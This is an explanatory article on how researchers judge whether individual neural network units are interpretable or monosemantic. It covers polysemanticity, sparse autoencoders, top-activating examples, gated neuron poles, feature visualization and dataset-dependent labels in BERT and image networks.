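# Measuring how interpretable and monosemantic individual neural network units are

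## What a unit is and what it means to call it interpretable

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers whose meaning is not obvious. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers stand for. One of its oldest approaches is to take one number at a time, find the inputs that make it large, and look for what those inputs have in common. Sometimes they clearly share a feature, such as curves, dogs' heads or Korean text, but other times they are a jumble. Researchers have devised many measures to tell these cases apart. The measures can disagree, partly because the word "interpretable" covers several different properties.

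### Layers, units and activations

A network works through its input in steps, or layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and computes a new list from it. A *unit* is a component that contributes one number. In the simplest case it multiplies every incoming number x by a weight w, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

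a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's *activation* on that input. For example, if a unit has weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, incoming numbers of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. Incoming numbers of 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. Researchers say that a unit "fires" when its activation is high. Training adjusts the weights only to improve the network's final output. Nobody assigns the unit a subject, so if it has one, someone has to find it afterwards.

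Much of the early work was on InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier from 2014 whose units are *channels*. A channel applies one small set of weights at every position in the image, so it outputs a grid of activations, one for each patch. To get a single number for a whole image, researchers usually take the highest activation or the average. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a family of channels in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each channel to a different orientation.

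Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most are transformers, in which attention blocks that carry information between tokens alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks that process each token separately. The hidden units of an MLP block are its *neurons*, and each has one activation per token. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, mentions a neuron for the ship Titanic that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and the steam engines of the period. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which has first gone through a smooth variant of ReLU, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The text that produces positive activations may be quite different from the text that produces negative ones, so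 researchers examine the two signs, or *poles*, separately.

*Sparse autoencoder latents* are units of a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, started from a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They collected its MLP activations on 8 billion tokens and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite each list of 512 numbers, x, as a sum of a few components:

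x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

Each d is a fixed direction, a particular mixture of the 512 neurons, and each f is the activation of one latent. A latent computes f from x with weights and a ReLU, much as an ordinary unit does. Training penalises the error in the rewritten list and the total of the latents' activations, and the second penalty keeps most latents at zero on any given token. The dictionary can be far larger than the layer it describes. Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents and studied one with 4,096 in detail. One neuron in their small model fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. The autoencoder is meant to give such kinds of text their own latents.

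### One concept or several

A unit is *monosemantic* if it responds to one concept and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. The standard example of a polysemantic unit is 4e:55, in a late layer of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle feature and decided, based on feature visualization, that they did not. Feature visualization adjusts an image step by step to maximize the unit's activation. The resulting images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

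Units with several meanings make it hard to trace how a network computes. If one unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections and can't be read as any one of them. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), this was a major limitation of the original attempt to reverse-engineer InceptionV1, and the researchers knew it at the time.

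Many researchers moved from neurons to SAE latents because they attributed polysemantic neurons to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. SAEs offered a way to separate these combinations. Since October 2026, Cammarata and others have disputed this move, arguing that the neurons of current language models are legible as they are and that roughly 90% of neuron poles in one model have one main job.

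Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do, which removed one of the reasons for training an SAE. There are still other reasons to be sceptical of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that the neurons of AlexNet, an older image classifier, give less complete and less interpretable explanations than the directions along which its activations vary most. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that the number of neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged rises with the model's size, about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, so a larger model has more neurons to interpret even if each one is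 readable.

Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly after A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, and there is no superposition because, with only one neuron, no feature can be spread over several. So forcing a network to use few neurons at a time does not guarantee that each neuron has one meaning.

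### Four questions

Someone who calls a unit interpretable may be giving an answer to any of these:

1. Can a person see a pattern in the inputs that activate it?
2. Is there only one pattern?
3. Does a short label predict its activations, including on inputs that played no part in writing the label?
4. Does the unit do one thing in the network, in the sense that its activation pushes later layers towards the same result each time?

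Different definitions of "interpretable" can give different answers for the same neuron. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 tokens in a large collection of text, and its 20 strongest activations all occur in passages about rivers. Further down the ranking, 400 of the 1,000 occur in passages about loans. All 1,000 activations come just before the word "bank", and the neuron makes "bank" a more likely next word.

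A person who looks at the top 20 sees a clear pattern, rivers, but the neuron also has a second pattern, loans, which the top 20 do not contain. The label "rivers" predicts the neuron's activity poorly. Its specificity, the share of the unit's activations that fit the label, is only 60% (600 of 1,000). If the collection has 30,000 tokens in river passages, its sensitivity, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit is active, is only 2%. Yet the neuron does one thing in the network. The label "the next word is 'bank'" would fit it almost perfectly, though nobody would arrive at that label by asking what the passages are about. If the later layers gave the neuron's output no weight, the first three answers would stay the same, but the fourth would be that the unit does nothing.

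Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron in a transformer adds its activation times one fixed list of numbers to the running record that all later layers draw on. A neuron can therefore fire for unrelated reasons and still make the same contribution. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, that adds the token "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention "John". Cammarata had the same problem with the Titanic neuron. An analysis tool reported unrelated jobs for it that often turned out to be cases in which the next word was "boat", but the tool had examined only the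 text before each activation.

Researchers differ over which question matters most. Bricken and colleagues wanted a unit's activating inputs to make sense on varied data and its downstream effects to be consistent with those inputs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, treat the neuron's role in the computation as primary and the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. They also list three ways neurons could have proved hopeless to interpret. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, leaving only groups of neurons or directions meaningful. Each neuron might take extreme values on inputs too varied for any short description. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when, and how strongly, a neuron fires. These correspond fairly closely to the fourth, second and third questions. None corresponds to the first question,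 whether someone notices a pattern, which gives the weakest of the four results.

### What counts as one concept

Counting a unit's concepts requires deciding where one concept stops and the next begins. The definition of polysemantic uses the word "unrelated" but doesn't settle where that boundary lies.

InceptionV1 has units that respond to dog heads facing left, others that respond to dog heads facing right, and later units that combine the two. Olah and colleagues call such a combined unit *multifaceted* rather than polysemantic, because the distinct cases it covers belong together. Neuroscientists found a more varied example in the human brain, a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. OpenAI took that neuron as the precedent for similar units in CLIP, its 2021 image model. A photograph and a written name look nothing alike,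 so they belong together only when judged by whom they refer to.

The number of meanings a unit has depends on how finely the list of concepts is divided. A unit that fires on saloons, lorries and buses is monosemantic if the list has only "vehicle", but has three meanings if the list separates the three. Network size matters too. Cammarata trained modified versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks a single car neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific cars instead. On a fine enough list, the small network would look more polysemantic than the large one, even if the neurons in both were equally sensible.

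Counting a neuron's concepts is harder when what it detects has drifted. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step is natural, but the first and last have nothing visible in common. Someone who knows this history will probably call it one concept with offshoots, while someone who sees only the finished neuron may well call it two. Cammarata concedes that the share of neurons that detect only one thing depends on such choices, for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one concept, but thinks the exact figure matters little for interpretability. That may be right, but percentages of monosemantic units from different studies are comparable only if the studies divide concepts the same way.

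Even the cat and car unit is in question again. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) says that Cammarata, who worked on the 2020 account, now thinks the unit responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the unit should also fire on V shapes that belong to neither, which researchers could test with drawn shapes. In the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the wider claim that AI models may be easier to understand as little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much.

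### Kinds of evidence

The methods for judging units fall into five families, according to the evidence they use. The oldest family, which also takes the least effort, collects the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and shows them to someone. It doesn't require a prior idea of what the unit might respond to. It mainly addresses the first question, because it leaves out inputs that activate the unit less strongly.

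Labelled data allow firmer answers. People first mark which images, or which regions of them, contain a given concept, and a formula then measures how well the unit's activations match the marks. The labels fix in advance how broad or narrow the concepts are, but a unit that responds to an unlabelled concept will score badly, however clear its meaning.

Other methods rely on people or language models as judges. A judge sees some of a unit's inputs, or a written description of the unit, and predicts how the unit behaves on other inputs, which addresses the third question directly. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey methods for producing such descriptions of neurons, attention heads and SAE latents. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) use experiments with human judges to compare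 neurons with the units of learned dictionaries.

Activation statistics use either no concepts or only the dataset's class labels. They measure how rarely a unit fires, how extreme its rare values are, or how far its average activation for one class exceeds its average for the rest. A unit may score high because it fires rarely and strongly, even if nobody can make sense of the inputs it fires on.

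Interventions address the fourth question. A researcher sets a unit's activation to zero, or raises it, and records what happens to the output.

A researcher can combine families, as Olah and colleagues did thoroughly for the curve channels. They generated images that maximise each channel's activation, inspected real photographs that activate it strongly and moderately, and tested it on synthetic curves of varying orientation and curvature. They also rotated photographs and found that as one channel's activation fell, that of the channel for the next orientation rose. They then traced the weights from earlier line and curve channels into each detector and checked that later units for circles and spirals use it as expected. Finally, they set weights by hand to build a curve detector that closely mimicked the original. After all seven tests, they still could not rule out that some rare second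 kind of input also makes the channels fire.

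## Reading a unit from its top-activating examples

Most attempts to interpret a unit start with much less evidence than Olah and colleagues gathered on the curve channels. They start with the unit's *top-activating examples*, the inputs on which its activation is highest. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a *probe dataset*, the images or texts on which to examine the unit. It need not resemble the network's training data.
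2. Run the network on the dataset and record the unit's activation on every image patch or token.
3. Keep the k inputs with the highest activations.
4. Display each one with the responsible patch or token marked.
5. Look for what the marked places have in common, and name it.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons*, applies this method to all 458,752 MLP neurons of an open language model. Running the model on 4 million text examples took about 12 hours on one graphics processor and gave 32 snippets per neuron, more than 14 million in all. Storing every activation would be impractical, since 458,752 neurons produce about nine trillion numbers on even 20 million tokens. The usual solution is to keep a running list of each unit's k highest activations and discard the rest, so looking at weaker activations requires running the model again.

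### Choices that shape the list

The value of k is usually small because someone has to read the examples. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for viewing neurons, keeps 16 examples per list and includes each text only once, even if many of its tokens strongly activate the neuron. Otherwise, a page that repeats one phrase fifty times could fill the whole list.

Context length involves two choices, how much text the model reads and how much of it to display. GLUScope runs on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, whereas *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used sequences of 95 tokens, 30 of which were a fixed opening. A neuron's response to something 500 tokens back can't appear in so short a sequence. For display, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing units, has a setting that shows 24 tokens around the strongest activation, while the LessWrong post shows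 64. In models that read from left to right, the tokens after the marked one can't have affected the activation, but they can reveal what the neuron helps to predict, as with Cammarata's "boat" examples.

For images, the equivalent choice is how to crop. Each activation in a channel's grid depends on a limited region of the image, and cropping to that region shows what could have caused it. In late layers the region may cover most of the image, so cropping removes very little.

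Researchers increasingly use a language model to name units. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, trace the approach to work in which GPT-4 received passages that activated a GPT-2 neuron and wrote a short interpretation. In one prompt, the research group EleutherAI asks the model to pick out interesting activating tokens, write down what the examples share, list the tokens that the unit makes more likely, and then write an explanation. Choi and colleagues got better descriptions by marking the strongly activating tokens within the text than by listing every token beside its activation.

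The dataset can matter more than any of these choices. Neurons in BERT, an older language model, appeared to stand for one concept on one dataset and an unrelated concept on another.

### Early versions

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, paired a channel's strongest examples with images showing which parts of each image patch had activated it. To make each image, they kept one activation, set the rest of the layer to zero, and ran the result backwards through the network to the pixels. Each backward step undid one operation of the forward pass. For example, where the network had kept only the highest value in a small area, the backward pass put that value back in its recorded position. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, objects that interpreting such images is subjective because it typically relies on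 researchers' visual inspection.

In 2015, Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers the top images for units in a network trained to recognize scenes, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that didn't fit. This test doesn't cover inputs below the top of the ranking. A coherent set of images also doesn't show that the unit itself is special, because Szegedy and colleagues had found in 2013 that the top images for arbitrary mixtures of units could look just as coherent.

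### What twenty examples leave out

Suppose a unit fires on 1% of the tokens in a probe dataset of 10 million. It fires 100,000 times, so a list of its top 20 examples shows only one in 5,000 of its firings. The list is also biased, unlike a random sample of the same size, because it includes only the strongest firings.

For example, suppose that 90,000 of the firings are on concept A and 10,000 are on concept B. For each concept, activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 2 for A and 5 for B. The 20 strongest activations on B all lie above roughly 7.9, and the expected number of activations on A above that level is about 0.0002. The top 20 will therefore almost certainly all be on B, and the unit will look monosemantic even though 90% of its firings are on A.

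Random sampling would correct this, but it often misses rare concepts. If a concept accounts for a share q of the firings, n random examples miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Twenty examples miss a concept with a 10% share about 12% of the time and one with a 1% share about 82% of the time. It takes about 300 examples to reduce the second figure to 5%.

An alternative is to show examples from several parts of the activation range. The neuron viewer in OpenAI's Transformer Debugger shows separate sets for bands such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50% of activations. The range can be divided by percentile, which is based on how many activations fall in each band, or by fraction of the maximum, which is based on their strength. The two methods can give very different bands when a unit has a few very high values. Cammarata prefers to use each neuron's own activation range rather than standardize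 across neurons. He also reports that weaker activations mostly come from related things, so a neuron for Donald Trump also responds to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

The best argument for looking at top-activating examples is that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai objects that this did not touch one group of neurons that processes every token. Counting that group, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%.

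Even if the finding holds exactly, it does little to justify reading only 20 examples. For a neuron that processes all 10 million tokens, the top 3% is 300,000 activations, so 20 examples are one in 15,000 of those. Choi and colleagues described neurons from top examples only, and sometimes found that the model behaviour they wanted to explain depended on lower activations. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content.

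*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) offers indirect evidence that a list of top-activating examples can miss a lot about a neuron. The method splits each neuron's weights into several components, describes each component separately and combines the descriptions. In head-to-head comparisons, the combined descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions optimized on the neuron's top-activating inputs.

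### Positive and negative poles

Ranking from the highest activation downwards assumes that a unit has something to say only when it is positive. That is true of a ReLU unit, but not of the gated neurons in most current language models. If g (the gate) and h are such a neuron's two weighted sums, its activation is:

a = Swish(g) × h, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

Swish(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. In between, it dips to about −0.28. With g = 3 and h = −2, the activation Swish(g) × h is about −5.7. Because a unit can have strongly negative activations like this one, its positive and negative activations need separate lists of examples.

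Choi and colleagues listed examples separately for the strongest positive and negative activations of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron's most positive activations were on text about the eastern Sierra, beers from the east coast and a timestamp in US Eastern time, while its most negative were on Portland, Puget Sound and a town in Washington state. Ranking only the positive activations would make this look like a neuron for the east and miss the contrast with the west.

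The positive sign also has no special significance. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), an earlier paper by Gerstner and Schütze, points out that reversing the signs of both the weights behind h and the neuron's output vector (the fixed list of numbers that its activation multiplies) leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. But the reversal swaps the neuron's positive and negative ends, so a positive-only ranking covers whichever end happened to be positive after training. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe has an open gate only when its activation is negative, so its important examples are all at the negative end.

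Two lists may still not be enough. A positive activation can come from two positive sums or from two negative ones, and the second kind is usually small. With g = −1.3 and h = −2, the activation is about +0.56, a tenth of the size of the −5.7 above. GLUScope keeps separate lists for all four combinations of signs. Gerstner and Schütze used it on a neuron in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the word "again":

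| Gate g | Other sum h | Activation | What the strongest examples share |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | no obvious pattern |
| positive | negative | negative | the next word is often an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| negative | positive | negative | no obvious pattern |
| negative | negative | positive, usually weak | "again" is often the next word, or a plausible one |

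The double-negative case made up 17% of the neuron's activations and was the only one clearly linked to "again". It would not have appeared in a list of either the top positive or the top negative examples, because the other combinations produced stronger activations.

Negative values can matter even in models without gates. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons in the Pythia models makes syntactic distinctions using negative weighted sums, which the activation function maps almost to zero.

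Percentages also depend on whether one counts poles or whole neurons. Cammarata's 90% estimate is a share of poles, so a neuron with two unrelated poles, each clean on its own, would count as two successes. Someone counting whole neurons could call the same neuron polysemantic.

### Building an input instead of finding one

Feature visualization replaces the search through a dataset with optimization. The input x starts as random noise, and each step changes it, but not the network's weights, by the rule:

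x ← x + η ∇ₓa(x)

Here ∇ₓa(x) is the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel affects a, and η sets the step size. In practice, researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images. This method can separate what activates a unit from what usually appears alongside it. If a unit's top photographs all show dogs on grass, we can't tell from them whether the dogs or the grass matter, but an optimized image may contain only the dog.

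Optimizing an input to maximize a neuron's activation works poorly for words. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) optimized an input vector for each of 924 BERT neurons. The optimized vectors produced a mean activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the real word that activated each neuron most. They didn't resemble any word, with an average cosine similarity to the nearest one of 0.12, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". Baeumel and colleagues conclude that describing a neuron by its best word captures only about 3% of its potential. The result could also mean that the neuron's response to the optimized vectors hardly matters, because they are so unlike the real words that BERT's first layer receives. The comparison also used words in isolation, and a neuron might respond much more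 strongly to a word in a sentence.

### Can a visualization be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, set out to make visualizations that had nothing to do with a unit's normal behaviour. They began with two output units of InceptionV1, F for feathers and D for doughnuts, and added a classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. They then wired up three more units. In effect, with k a large constant:

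B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A behaves like the feather unit. During visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A behaves like the doughnut unit. Visualizing A therefore produces a doughnut, though on photographs A responds only to feathers. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time, an easy task because optimization starts from noise and never produces anything much like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues applied the same method to the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the units' visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

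Another version works without a classifier because optimized images drive units far beyond the activations that natural images produce. Geirhos and colleagues added units with a threshold too high for any natural image to cross. In ResNet-50, another image-classification network, this made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing accuracy.

Both tricks require someone to tamper with the network. They matter directly to an auditor inspecting a model that its developer might have altered, but they don't show that visualizations of an unaltered network mislead. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unmodified InceptionV1. At each layer, they compared the activations caused by the visualization of an output class with those caused by photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class,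 and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose in the last third.

This result is more worrying for everyday use, but it covers only output units. A visualization could still correctly show what a unit in the middle of the network prefers. It could also identify a cause of high activation that acts through an unusual path in the network.

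Even a perfect visualization of a unit guarantees little about its activations on other inputs. Suppose it shows the inputs that give the unit its highest and lowest activations, along with both values. Guessing the midpoint for every other input is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit there is another with the same two extremes whose activations the rule gets wrong by at least half the range. There is no guaranteed way even to predict whether a new input's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value. Of the function classes they studied, only constant functions and straight-line functions of a single number allowed reliable prediction throughout.

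The theorem concerns guarantees and doesn't establish how often visualizations of real units mislead. It also bears on top-activating examples, which fix a unit's activation on k inputs instead of one and leave its activations on other inputs just as unconstrained. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualization to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside dataset examples. They also cite Nanfack and colleagues (2024), who show that someone can manipulate a unit's dataset examples too, so those examples aren't a complete safeguard.

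More recent work on language models also builds inputs, but without using gradients. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe neurons in words, then used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A language model could receive this text as input, unlike an optimized vector. Strong activation shows that the description includes something that drives the neuron, but the neuron may also fire on things the description omits.

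## How a unit's apparent meaning changes with the dataset

A unit's top-activating examples can only come from the probe dataset, so if that dataset is narrow, a theme they share may reflect the dataset more than the unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences from several collections of text by how strongly they activated the same BERT unit, and each collection produced a different clear theme.

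### One neuron, three themes

The unit was neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. On 164,246 questions from the website Quora, its strongest examples included several that asked about the meaning of a song by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash or Tears for Fears. On 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, the strongest examples opened with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. On 198,085 sentences from novels, the strongest examples described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who had seen only one of these lists could have confidently given the neuron a meaning, but that meaning would have depended on the dataset.

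For the full experiment, the researchers added 203,736 sentences from a wider sample of Wikipedia, making 624,712 in all. BERT puts a special marker at the start of each sentence, and its final layer gives that marker a list of 768 numbers, which researchers often use as a summary of the sentence, or *embedding*. A "neuron" in this study is one of the 768 numbers. As a control, Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked the sentences along random directions. For an embedding x and a list of random weights v, a sentence's score is

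v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₇₆₈x₇₆₈

A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

Six annotators judged sets of ten sentences, with two annotators for each set. Each set contained either the sentences with the highest activations for a neuron, those with the highest activations for a random direction, or randomly chosen sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not how its sentences had been chosen. They recorded whether the sentences shared a pattern, which could be a topic, a phrase or a structural property such as length.

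| What the annotators saw | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Top-activating sentences clearly have more in common than random ones. But random directions did as well as neurons, much as Szegedy and colleagues had found for arbitrary mixtures of image units. In the last row, annotators counted separately found a pattern in about a third of the random sets, so relying on one reader is risky.

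Across the four corpora, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. This average is probably based on very few neurons. Of the 25 neuron sets, 5 came from Quora, 8 from the question-answering dataset, 6 from the wider Wikipedia sample and 6 from novels, so the annotators apparently judged at most five neurons on all four corpora.

### Why the themes appear

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be true at once. The first is that each corpus occupies its own region of the embedding space. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its embedding alone with high accuracy.

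Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers. Corpus A contains recipes at (2, 5) and poems at (0, 5). Corpus B contains court rulings at (2, −5) and football reports at (0, −5). A unit that outputs the first number gives 2 for recipes and court rulings and 0 for everything else. It looks like a recipe unit on corpus A and a legal unit on corpus B, but both labels are wrong.

Separate regions explain why the themes differ between corpora, but not why there are themes at all. Sentences with similar embeddings tend to have similar meanings, so the ten sentences at the far end of a direction may share a theme because their embeddings are close together, whatever the direction represents.

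To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar each top sentence was to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole space, and how similar it was to the other top sentences. They then scored the overlap between these two groups of similarities from 0 to 1. Sets of top sentences in which annotators had found a pattern scored 0.026 on average, and sets without one scored 0.010. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but both scores are close to zero, so they don't establish Bolukbasi and colleagues' conclusion that neighbourhoods are the main source of the patterns.

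The third explanation is annotator error. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether unusual sentences produced the illusion, since a few of them dominate the rankings. On Quora, the 1% of questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in neurons' top tens, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted after they removed the most distant 10% of questions.

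### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A *global concept* has a direction that works everywhere. Starting from any sentence and moving in that direction, one finds more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A *dataset-level concept* has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies.
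- A *local concept* is a cluster without a direction. The sentences around an equation are also mathematical, but there is no direction in which mathematics becomes steadily more common.

They looked for directions by using single tokens as stand-ins for concepts, limited to the 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus. They sorted the sentences into five equal bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether each token became steadily more common or steadily rarer from the weakest band to the strongest. Five numbers in random order would be in steadily rising or falling order 2 times in 120, or 1.7% of the time.

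Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs had a steady trend. The share with a trend in each of two corpora was 7% to 11%, in each of three it was 3% to 4%, and in all four it was 1.9%. If a pair's results in different corpora were independent, only about 0.5% of pairs would have a trend in all four (0.270 × 0.227 × 0.296 × 0.278), so BERT does seem to have some global directions. But a trend in any one corpus held in the other three only 6% to 8% of the time.

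The tokens with the most trends across all four corpora were mostly grammatical words such as "can", "is" and "that". The word "can" changed steadily along 120 of the 768 neurons. These grammatical words are very different from the themes people see in lists of ten sentences, such as song meanings or military history.

A reader may also miss a global concept in a top-ten list. If a direction combines ten global concepts, the ten sentences that activate it most strongly could include one for each, and the reader would see no pattern.

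### What the BERT result covers

The study examined only final-layer sentence embeddings from BERT, which is now a very old model, though Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at two earlier layers and thought the same thing happened there. More importantly, each of their "neurons" is one coordinate of the residual stream, the vector that BERT's layers add to, rather than an MLP neuron. An MLP neuron has its own activation function, which gives training some reason to make it meaningful by itself. This difference may be why the study's neurons looked no more interpretable than random directions.

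This limits what the study can show about MLP neurons, though the study has influenced opinion about them. Shone and Dunlap cite it for the observation that explanations change with the dataset, which is one of the observations that led researchers to abandon neurons.

Researchers also disagree about what the result means. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes it to subtle polysemanticity. On this account, neuron 221 responds to both song questions and dated events, but each corpus contains only some of its meanings. If the themes come from neighbourhoods instead, the neuron may not respond to any of them. One could distinguish these explanations by inserting the same dated sentences into each corpus. If the neuron responds to dated events, those sentences should rank near the top in every corpus. If they rank near the top only among Wikipedia sentences, the label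 is an artefact of the corpus.

### Labels for image units

Image networks have a similar problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. They labelled its units with Network Dissection, which compares the image regions where a unit is active with regions people have marked as containing a concept. The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU (the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover), provided the IoU exceeds 0.04.

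They ran this method separately on two collections of labelled images, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103). On both, 123 units received a label. The paper's main text counts 60 units with very different labels, and its appendix counts 69, so roughly half the units changed meaning with the dataset. Here are some examples, with the IoU in brackets:

| Unit | Label on ADE20k | Label on Pascal |
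|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | television (0.086) |

The first pair of labels differs only in vocabulary, and the second could easily come from the same photographs. The other three pairs are harder to reconcile. These units may be polysemantic, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 units passed the 0.04 cut-off for both labels.

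A unit may also respond to something that neither dataset labels. Three units labeled chair, pool table and swivel chair on ADE20k were labeled horse on Pascal. Perhaps they respond to legs beneath a wide body. This is only a guess, but one could test it with pictures of tables and horses whose legs are out of view.

The datasets differ in ways that could change a unit's label. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Bedroom images in ADE20k tend to show the whole room, while those in Pascal are often close views of a person or animal on a bed.

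The direction found for a concept also depends on the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues used TCAV, a method that finds the direction in a layer that best separates images containing a concept from images without it, to find directions for 32 concepts on each dataset. Each set of directions detected its concepts well on its own dataset, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. In Bolukbasi's terms, these are dataset-level concepts.

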